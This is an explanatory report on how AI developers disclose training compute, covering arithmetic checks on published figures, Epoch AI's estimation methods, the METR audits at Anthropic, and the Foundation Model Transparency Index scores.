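The simplest compromise for a developer worried about competitors is to publish a rounded total. In the example, publishing the successor's compute as 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would mean that the true value was between 0.95 and 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would narrow the estimate of compute's share of the progress from 26–74% to 49–59%. This is precise enough for most public purposes. Google's objection to "specific numbers" is weak here, because the index asks for only one significant figure.

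Wide ranges are much less useful. If the developer gave only the order of magnitude, as the EU's form does for national authorities, "10²⁶" could mean anything up to 10²⁷. Compute could then account for anywhere from 50% to 100% of the improvement, so readers wouldn't know whether the company's methods had improved at all. A range whose upper limit is twice its lower limit, such as 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Boulder, would be a better compromise.

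Publishing a rounded figure or a range wouldn't hide a tenfold lead in efficiency, but delaying publication would give the developer time to benefit from it. A year's delay would matter little to historians of technology and researchers who study long-term trends, but much more to governments that need to react quickly and to anyone checking a current commitment. A delay is therefore better than permanent secrecy but worse than a rounded figure at release. The commercial argument for secrecy also weakens with time, since a developer can hardly use it to justify withholding the compute of a model it stopped selling years ago.

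### Confidential access

Developers can also show the figures to a few trusted outsiders. Anthropic did this in 2026, when METR investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

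This nearly answers Bachler's question for one company, and Anthropic didn't have to publish its compute. However, METR explained why the pace had increased and did not measure how much of all progress comes from compute.

Readers also have to take much of the answer on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to prevent confidential details from speeding up its competitors' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions, list important evidence it couldn't discuss, and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

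Anthropic's reason is plausible for withholding research methods or results from unreleased models, though outsiders can't judge redactions they can't see. It is much less persuasive for withholding a rounded compute total for a model already on sale.

The redactions matter because experts could disagree about the evidence. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Tadepalli's disagreement with METR depends partly on how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew, which a published figure would have shown.

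A company can give reviewers confidential access without controlling their conclusions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the redactions planned for the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report and was free to publish this disagreement.

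Cotra, who works at METR, still prefers published evidence where possible. Her argument concerns the risk of losing control of AI, but much of it applies to compute too. Outside scientists need to see the evidence to form their own views and to judge whether an evaluator did well. Companies also learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult. Anthropic wants to prevent this kind of learning about more capable models, so the case for publication depends on what competitors would learn.

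Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, also describes practical limits on METR's earlier study of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance how each question related to risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, until the companies finished their redactions, only a small group within METR could discuss the answers.

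Cotra discusses a far more radical alternative, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which would let everyone see almost everything that one AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture. She thinks this would make AI much easier to govern, but acknowledges that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

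Publishing a rounded compute figure would require no such sacrifice. An auditor with METR's level of access could confirm the figure against the company's records without making those records public.

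## Checking a published figure and estimating a missing one

Readers can catch many errors in a published figure without seeing the developer's records, by comparing it with the other figures in the same document. If the developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to estimate the figure, and their estimates for the largest closed models can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Four checks on a disclosure

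1. Calculate 6ND from the active parameters and training tokens. If the developer's own total is noticeably different, look for the reason, such as attention over long texts or a training stage that only one of the figures includes.
2. Divide that count by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed in the reported GPU-hours. The result is the implied utilisation. Anything above 60% suggests an error, and anything below 20% needs an explanation.
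3. Divide the GPU-hours by the number of chips and compare the result with the reported duration.
4. Divide the cost by the GPU-hours and compare the result with rental prices at the time.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which the company revised in February 2025, has enough information for all four checks. The first three rows of the table cover pretraining only.

| Check | DeepSeek's figures | Result |
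|---|---|---|
| Count from the model | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours | 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak |
| Duration | 2,048 chips, 3.7 days per trillion tokens | 54 days from the GPU-hours, 55 from the daily rate |
| Cost | $5.576 million for 2.788 million GPU-hours | $2 per GPU-hour |

Utilisation takes the most judgement. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, so 17% is the more relevant figure. It is slightly low, which isn't surprising for a mixture-of-experts model, especially on H800s, which exchange data more slowly than H100s. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40% of the FP8 peak would have estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the count from the model.

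Two of these checks show only that DeepSeek's arithmetic is right, because DeepSeek calculated the 3.7 days from the GPU-hours and the cluster size, and the cost from the GPU-hours and an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The first two checks limit how wrong the GPU-hours could be. If DeepSeek had hidden nine-tenths of them, its chips would have had to run at 3.5% of their 16-bit peak, or it would have had to train V3 on about ten times as many tokens as it reported, and neither is likely. The checks don't cover experiments, which DeepSeek openly excluded from its figure.

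DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 allows fewer checks. It reports about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero, which matches the 101,000 GPU-hours, but it gives no token total that readers could use to calculate the compute.

The cost check can help with the conflict in IBM's figures for Granite 3.0 8B, where the reported total is 832,102 GPU-hours but the number of chips and the duration imply 2.2 million. If the $2 million that IBM gave for its final pretraining run refers to the same run, the price was about $2.40 per GPU-hour on the first figure and $0.90 on the second. A price of $2.40 is normal for an H100, while $0.90 is implausibly low, so the 832,102 is probably right. The check is more useful when the cost comes from a separate record, so this is only weak evidence if IBM calculated the cost from the GPU-hours.

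Readers can also check a claimed cluster against the electricity available at its site. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers, and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead in 2025. By this method, 100,000 H100s draw about 138 megawatts, so a site with a 50-megawatt connection couldn't have run them all.

### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

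Epoch AI records a developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it estimates the figure using one or more of four methods. The examples come from its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Method | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Parameters and training tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware | Chips, duration and an assumed utilisation | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
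| Cost | Training cost and a rental price | Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Benchmarks | Test scores, and other models with known compute | Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's dense 16-bit peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP per second, those chips could have performed 6.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies a utilisation of 31% to 35%, which is plausible, but this check is only useful if the leaked figures are correct.

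Developers often provide only vague statements. *AI Models*, the main page of Epoch AI's database, gives the examples of "months" of training time and "trillions" of data points. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

Some compute estimates depend on estimates for other models. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much, and raised its estimate to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The assumption is reasonable, but it could be wrong if Inflection had improved its methods.

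### Working backwards from test scores

If there is too little information about a model's size, hardware or cost, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its performance. It collects benchmark scores for models with known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. The estimate is the median across the available benchmarks.

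Newer models need less compute for the same score, so old reference models would make the estimates too high. Epoch AI therefore used only reference models that were at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating them from the rest:

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 times too high |
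| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was the least accurate, probably because its developer's methods were unusually efficient, so it scored as well as models trained with far more compute.

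Estimating a model's compute from its test scores requires assuming a relationship between compute and performance, so researchers can't use the estimate to measure that relationship. They therefore can't rely on such estimates to study whether AI progress comes from more compute or better methods. Epoch AI tells users of its data to exclude them from this kind of analysis.

The method is also of little use for the newest models. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra computation when answering and their scores may relate differently to training compute. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released that model later than the reference models and the method would therefore have overestimated its compute.

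Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, avoids part of the problem because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to one from OpenAI. But a developer can lower the loss with more compute or with better methods, and outsiders still can't tell how much each contributed.

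### Confidence labels and coverage

Epoch AI gives each entry in its data one of three labels, each representing a 90% interval. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page, which presents this data, explains what each label is typically based on.

| Label | True value probably within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | A technical paper that reports 30,000 H100s for 45 days |
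| Likely | A factor of 10 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

These factors apply in both directions, so the top of a "Speculative" range is almost a thousand times the bottom. For GPT-4, which Epoch AI's documentation uses as an example of this label, the range is 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is far wider than the leaked hardware figures would suggest, and makes sense mainly as an allowance for the chance that those figures are wrong.

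The label describes the least certain of three values: training compute, number of parameters and amount of data. A model whose developer reported its exact compute can therefore still have a poor label if Epoch AI had to guess the number of parameters. Users of the database should also check the field that shows how Epoch AI obtained the compute figure.

As of December 2026, the database covers more than 3,700 models, of which 1,102 count as notable. A model can qualify by improving the state of the art, being highly cited, having more than a million monthly users, being historically significant or costing over $1 million to train. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models have no compute figure and that many of the models without one are the newest leading models. Most of the existing figures are Epoch AI's estimates, as Bachler shows, so the error ranges in the table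 apply to them.

Commercial secrecy doesn't explain all of the missing half, since the database goes back to 1950 and includes many academic models. It is the obvious explanation for the leading models, however. Ritchie shows a timeline of these models on which none of the compute figures comes directly from a company, so the model with the highest estimate may not have used the most compute.

### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

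OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is estimated to have used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. This figure can be roughly reconstructed from public statements about the model's hardware, though Epoch AI's own calculation may differ.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many parameters Astra has, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes, so outsiders can't calculate its training compute from the model itself. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, states that Astra isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so outsiders don't have to add the compute of an earlier base model.

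OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the company used the GPUs for pretraining, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026).

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell type. The headline figure is right, because the article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "more than 100,000 GPUs". The article's text instead refers to about 100,000 "server racks", which would make the estimate 72 times higher, because a rack of this type holds 72 GPUs.

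OpenAI hasn't published how long pretraining took. *GPT-6*, a commentator's page on the model, dates it to roughly January to July 2026, but OpenAI may not have used the whole cluster for Astra throughout that period. Each GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in dense 16-bit formats and twice as many in FP8. The table assumes exactly 100,000 GPUs and 40% utilisation.

| Time on the full cluster | 16-bit | FP8 |
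|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 109 days | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Epoch AI's estimate matches 109 days of 16-bit training or about 54 days in FP8. Both fit what OpenAI has said, but so does every other entry in the table, where the highest value is 12 times the lowest.

Epoch AI classes an estimate based on a vague but trustworthy source as "Likely". For Astra, that would give a range of 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A "Speculative" rating would widen the range to 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

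The hardware rules out much of either range. The cluster would have needed only 11 days to perform 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit formats, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI's largest training run was that short. Even at their full FP8 speed for 180 days, 100,000 GPUs would reach only 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A range of about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is more realistic, unless "more than 100,000" means far more.

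Two independent estimates of what large clusters can do support this. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, when H100s were the standard chip, that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs have about the same peak 16-bit throughput as 250,000 H100s. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. At that rate, a run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take Fairwater about two months.

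These checks concern the cluster OpenAI used for pretraining. OpenAI also trained Astra with reinforcement learning but hasn't said how much compute that took, so the total for all stages could be considerably higher than the pretraining figure.

### When a company corrects an estimate

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less.

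One outside estimate was at least three times too high, if the models concerned are among that majority. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov accepted that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less than 10²⁶ and revised the inputs:

| Input | Original guess | Revised guess |
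|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | FP8 | 16-bit |
| Compute by 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Together, the two changes reduce the estimated compute by a factor of about four. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute, and using a smaller model reduces it by a further factor of 2.1. When the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, a smaller model is also trained on fewer tokens, so compute is proportional to the square of the parameter count. The number format doesn't affect 6ND, but it does change how many chips Anthropic would have needed.

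McCandlish gave an upper limit for most models without naming them, so Anthropic hasn't confirmed Nesov's new figure. Nesov also pointed out that McCandlish's statement doesn't rule out more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models.

Epoch AI's estimates for earlier Claude models may also be too high. In 2025, Epoch estimated that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. McCandlish's limit doesn't cover that model, which Anthropic released in 2025, but the limit makes the lower part of the range more likely.

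Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 to $50 million, it would have bought 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming $2 per H100-hour and GPUs running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch's estimate is at the top of this range, so it is broadly consistent with Amodei's figure but may be on the high side.

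### What outsiders can't settle

More accurate estimates of final training runs wouldn't show how much compute a company used to develop a model. Epoch AI concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development probably took more compute. Its evidence is that OpenAI's projected annual spending on R&D compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion. That amount covers the whole company, so it doesn't show what share went to either model.

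Companies that go public sometimes disclose better data. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared the R&D compute spending in their IPO documents with estimates of their final training runs to find out whether companies that can learn from the leaders need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figures fitted that idea but Z.ai's didn't, and with only three companies in the comparison, the evidence was inconclusive.

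Estimates are also too imprecise for models that may be near a legal threshold, such as Kimi K3.

An evaluator with access to internal records could settle most of these questions. Training logs can show how many chips a run used, for how long, in which number format and at what speed, and the training code counts the tokens at each stage. Audited reports on how the company allocates its compute could also show which experiments and failed runs a published total leaves out.

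Anthropic plans to have the outside evaluators it hosts monitor measures such as compute allocation. But even after METR examined Anthropic's internal data on the acceleration of its research, both METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence showed. The amount of compute used in a finished run is much simpler to determine, because it depends on records rather than on a judgement about causes.

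The evaluator could help without publishing the exact total. For example, it could confirm that Epoch AI's estimate for a model was within a factor of two, or report that it was five times too high. Confirmed totals for a few recent closed models would help even more, because Epoch AI could use them as reference points for estimating others.

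## Scoring disclosure: how the transparency indices work and what they find

Measuring how common disclosure is requires asking many companies the same questions and scoring their answers by the same rules. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has done this in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 and then fell to 41, but about two-thirds of the fall comes from a change in which companies the index scored.

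### How a company gets its score

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and asked each to answer all 100 questions in a report on its flagship model. Companies had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) names the seven that wrote reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index team wrote reports on six other companies using their websites, model cards, papers and other official documents.

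The remaining companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, either didn't reply or declined. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The index also leaves out non-profit developers such as Ai2, although Ai2's Olmo models are among the best documented.

Two members of the team independently scored each answer 0 or 1. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people assigning the same share of points at random would agree on somewhat more than half, so the scoring is fairly reliable, though some decisions were clearly close.

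Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 answers. The average score rose by almost 10 points, and AI21's rose by 19.

For the six reports it wrote itself, the team also had an AI agent search for the same information. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company. Among the 34 indicators on how companies build their models, which include all those on compute, the average was only 0.5, so the team probably didn't overlook many published compute figures.

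### What earns a point

Nine indicators cover compute. Stanford CRFM publishes the conditions for each one alongside the companies' answers. The last column of the table shows which companies met them in 2025.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, final run | Amount in suitable units, normally FLOP, covering all training stages, with the method | IBM, Writer |
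| Compute including R&D | The same, plus the experiments that led to the final run | IBM, Writer |
| Duration | Time from start to finish, and hardware-hours with the type of chip | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips used for this particular model | AI21, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Compute provider | Who owns the hardware, with a reasonable attempt at a breakdown if there are several owners | Nine of the 13 |
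| Energy | Amount in suitable units, normally megawatt-hours, with the method | IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions | Tonnes emitted, with the method | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Water | Amount of clean water, with the method | IBM, Writer |
| Compute allocation | Compute given to each team involved in training the model, or an estimate for the past year | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |

A developer needs to give each number to only one significant figure. It can also earn the point for energy, emissions or water by explaining what information it lacks and why.

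Another seven indicators cover the architecture, the training stages and the amount of data:

| Indicator | What earns the point | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model properties | Types of input and output, components, size, and a clear description of the architecture, which may be incomplete | 6 |
| Deeper model properties | Enough detail for an outsider to implement the whole model, for example code or a configuration file | 5 |
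| Model dependencies | Every model from which this one derives and how, or a statement that there are none | 7 |
| Benchmarked inference | Time and compute needed for a specified task on specified hardware | 2 |
| Model stages | A clear and complete description of every training stage | About half |
| Model objectives | The purpose, method or measured effect of each stage | About half |
| Data size | Amount of data used in training, for each type of data | 5 |

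The condition for model size, like the EU's form, doesn't mention active parameters, so a developer of a mixture-of-experts model could earn the point by disclosing only the total parameter count.

The five companies that earned the point for deeper properties are the five with open-weight flagship models. These models normally come with a configuration file, so earning the point takes little extra effort.

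### Why Meta's GPU-hours didn't count

Meta answered four of the compute questions with the same figure, the 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours it took to pretrain Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The scorers rejected all four answers. For the questions on the final run's compute and on compute including R&D, the figure wasn't in FLOP. For the questions on duration and hardware, Meta hadn't said how long the runs lasted or how many chips it used.

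The last two decisions are fair, since readers can't work out either number from the GPU-hours. The decision on the final run's compute is much harsher. Applying the formula 6ND to the active parameters and training tokens on Meta's model card gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Stanford CRFM gave Writer the point for the same calculation (6 × 50 billion × 4 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), but not Meta, which had published the inputs without multiplying them.

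Meta lost the energy point in a similar way, by giving only the power of each GPU. Two more lines of arithmetic would probably have raised its compute score from two points to four, level with DeepSeek, without revealing anything new. Developers preparing a disclosure should do these calculations themselves.

The scorers were more lenient with Meta on data size. That condition requires a breakdown by type of data, such as text and images, but Meta got the point despite giving only one total for each model. The scorers recorded their reason as "22 trillion tokens", which is Maverick's total and leaves out Scout's 40 trillion.

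### The December 2025 results

The table shows each company's total and its points for compute and model information. Model information covers the first four indicators in the architecture table.

| Company and model | Report written by | Total out of 100 | Compute, out of 9 | Model information, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 9 (100%) | 4 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 9 (100%) | 3 |
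| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | 2 (22%) | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 1 (11%) | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 1 (11%) | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Index team | 32 | 4 (44%) | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 2 (22%) | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 1 (11%) | 3 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 0 | 0 |
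| Midjourney, V7 | Index team | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 1 (11%) | 0 |

(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Only the totals in this table fit their average of 40.69.)

A company's total score is a poor guide to what it discloses about compute. Anthropic scored no compute points but came fourth overall because it discloses much more about risks, safeguards and rules for use. DeepSeek came third for compute and eighth overall.

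The compute provider is the only one of the nine indicators that more than half of the companies disclosed, and it is usually the easiest to disclose. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI use their own clusters. On the other eight indicators, IBM and Writer earned all 16 available points, while the other 11 companies earned a combined five out of 88. AI21 earned one of the five for disclosing its number of chips, Meta earned one for its emissions, and DeepSeek earned the other three.

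IBM's and Writer's models are also fairly small. Stanford CRFM quotes 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP for IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, about half of Writer's figure, and both are far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Wan and colleagues add that the developers whose models used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, are also the most secretive about it.

The count of two companies nevertheless understates what the public can find out. Five companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed the amount of training data and earned the point for basic model properties. Readers can calculate the pretraining compute if the number of active parameters is also public, as it is for DeepSeek's and Meta's models. Two of the 13 companies therefore published a compute figure, and up to three more published enough for readers to calculate one. Outsiders have to rely on estimates for the other eight, including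 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

IBM and Writer also disclosed how much compute went into experiments, which hardly any company does. IBM reported 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, more than nine times the compute used in the 8B model's final run. Writer reported 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times what its final run used. The two ratios aren't comparable, because IBM's total includes the final runs of its other Granite 3.0 models.

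### What changed between the editions

The first edition scored ten companies using only what they had already published. The scores ranged from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta. Stanford HAI quoted one of the index's leaders as hoping the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

Seven months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators. Scores were higher, but this time the developers wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published. They disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several gave their training FLOP and hardware for the first time. For AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

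The 2024 reports mark which answers were new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, shows that IBM's figure of 2.5 trillion training tokens was already public. The rise in the average score reflects a real increase in public information, but companies released much of the new information only in response to the index's requests.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the index, in which the average score was 17 points lower than in the second. The team had changed the indicators, the companies and how it collected information, so the two averages don't measure the same thing.

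The change in companies is the easiest to correct for. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives their scores as 32, 26, 14 and 14. These four replaced five developers that had averaged more than 60 in 2024.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
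| The nine scored in both | About 55 | 49 | About −6 |
| The same nine without Mistral | About 55 | 53 | About −2 |

(The 2024 averages in the last two rows are approximate because AI21's score for that year is known only to have been less than ten points higher than in 2025.)

Mistral lost 37 points, the most of any company. The index scored its open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and its closed Medium 3, for which Mistral wrote no report, in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, so the gap between the most and least open companies widened much more than the average fell.

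The new indicators make even the corrected drop hard to interpret. The team kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. It deliberately made several stricter. For example, a developer could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The compute indicators changed less than most. The main difference is a clearer line between the final run and the whole of development. The best evidence of a real decline is therefore a company that answered a question in 2024 and gave less information, or none, in 2025:

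| Company | Item | 2024 answer | 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | None |
| AI21 Labs | Amount of data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 A100s | Type of chip and GPU-hours, but no number of chips |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None |

These losses aren't equally serious. AI21's two answers had let readers check its compute, while OpenAI's had told them something widely known. Meta also stopped describing its training stages and objectives, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. Each company was answering about a newer model and chose not to disclose the same facts about it, without retracting its earlier answers.

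Changes in compute disclosure were therefore mixed. IBM raised its score on how it builds its models by 12 points, while AI21, Meta and OpenAI withdrew information. Three withdrawals are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, but no company with a model near the top of Epoch AI's compute estimates disclosed more.

The project's website still presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, and the paper on it appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The scores describe companies' flagship models as of May 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Wan and colleagues expect later editions to show more openness about training data, because the EU now requires a public summary of it. They have no similar reason to expect more openness about compute, which developers report to the EU in confidence.

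### What the scores miss

Every indicator is worth one point. A developer earns as much for saying it used its own cluster as for publishing the compute of its final training run, and three of the nine compute points are for environmental effects that follow largely from the energy used. For readers interested in training compute, the score on that indicator is therefore more useful than the percentage for the group.

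The rule on missing information can distort the percentage further. A company that rents its chips could earn one point by naming its cloud provider and three more by explaining that the provider won't share data on energy, emissions or water. It would then score 44% for compute, the same as DeepSeek, without publishing any figures. The rule is reasonable for each indicator, because a company shouldn't lose points for facts it can't obtain. No company got a compute point this way in 2025, since every company that earned the energy, emissions or water points gave a figure.

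Writer's compute and cost figures, like its description of its chips, show that full marks don't guarantee consistency. Writer earned one point for reporting 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for all development and another for putting the model's whole cost at $7 to $8 million. One of these figures is probably wrong. That much compute would have taken about 8.4 million GPU-hours on H100s, even at their full 16-bit speed, so the reported cost would mean paying less than $1 per GPU-hour. At a realistic utilisation of 40% and $2 an hour, the cost would be about $42 million.

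IBM's answers on this are more consistent. It reported 7.7 million GPU-hours for the Granite 3.0 family at an assumed price of $2.25 each, or about $17 million in total, and attributed $10 million of its costs to the 8B model. But the index scored Granite 3.3. The scorers accepted the Granite 3.0 figures even though the hardware indicator covers the chips used for the model being scored.

Scoring a single model can also work against a company. Mistral published its study of Large 2's environmental footprint in July 2025, while the scoring was under way, but got no points for emissions or water because the index scored Medium 3.

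Companies that wrote their own reports scored much higher, averaging 54 against 25 for the others. One reason is that a company can add unpublished facts to its own report. For 59% of the indicators on how companies build models, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with. Six indicators depend on things anyone can see, such as published weights or terms of use, and the companies that wrote reports averaged more points on those too, 4.6 against 3.5.

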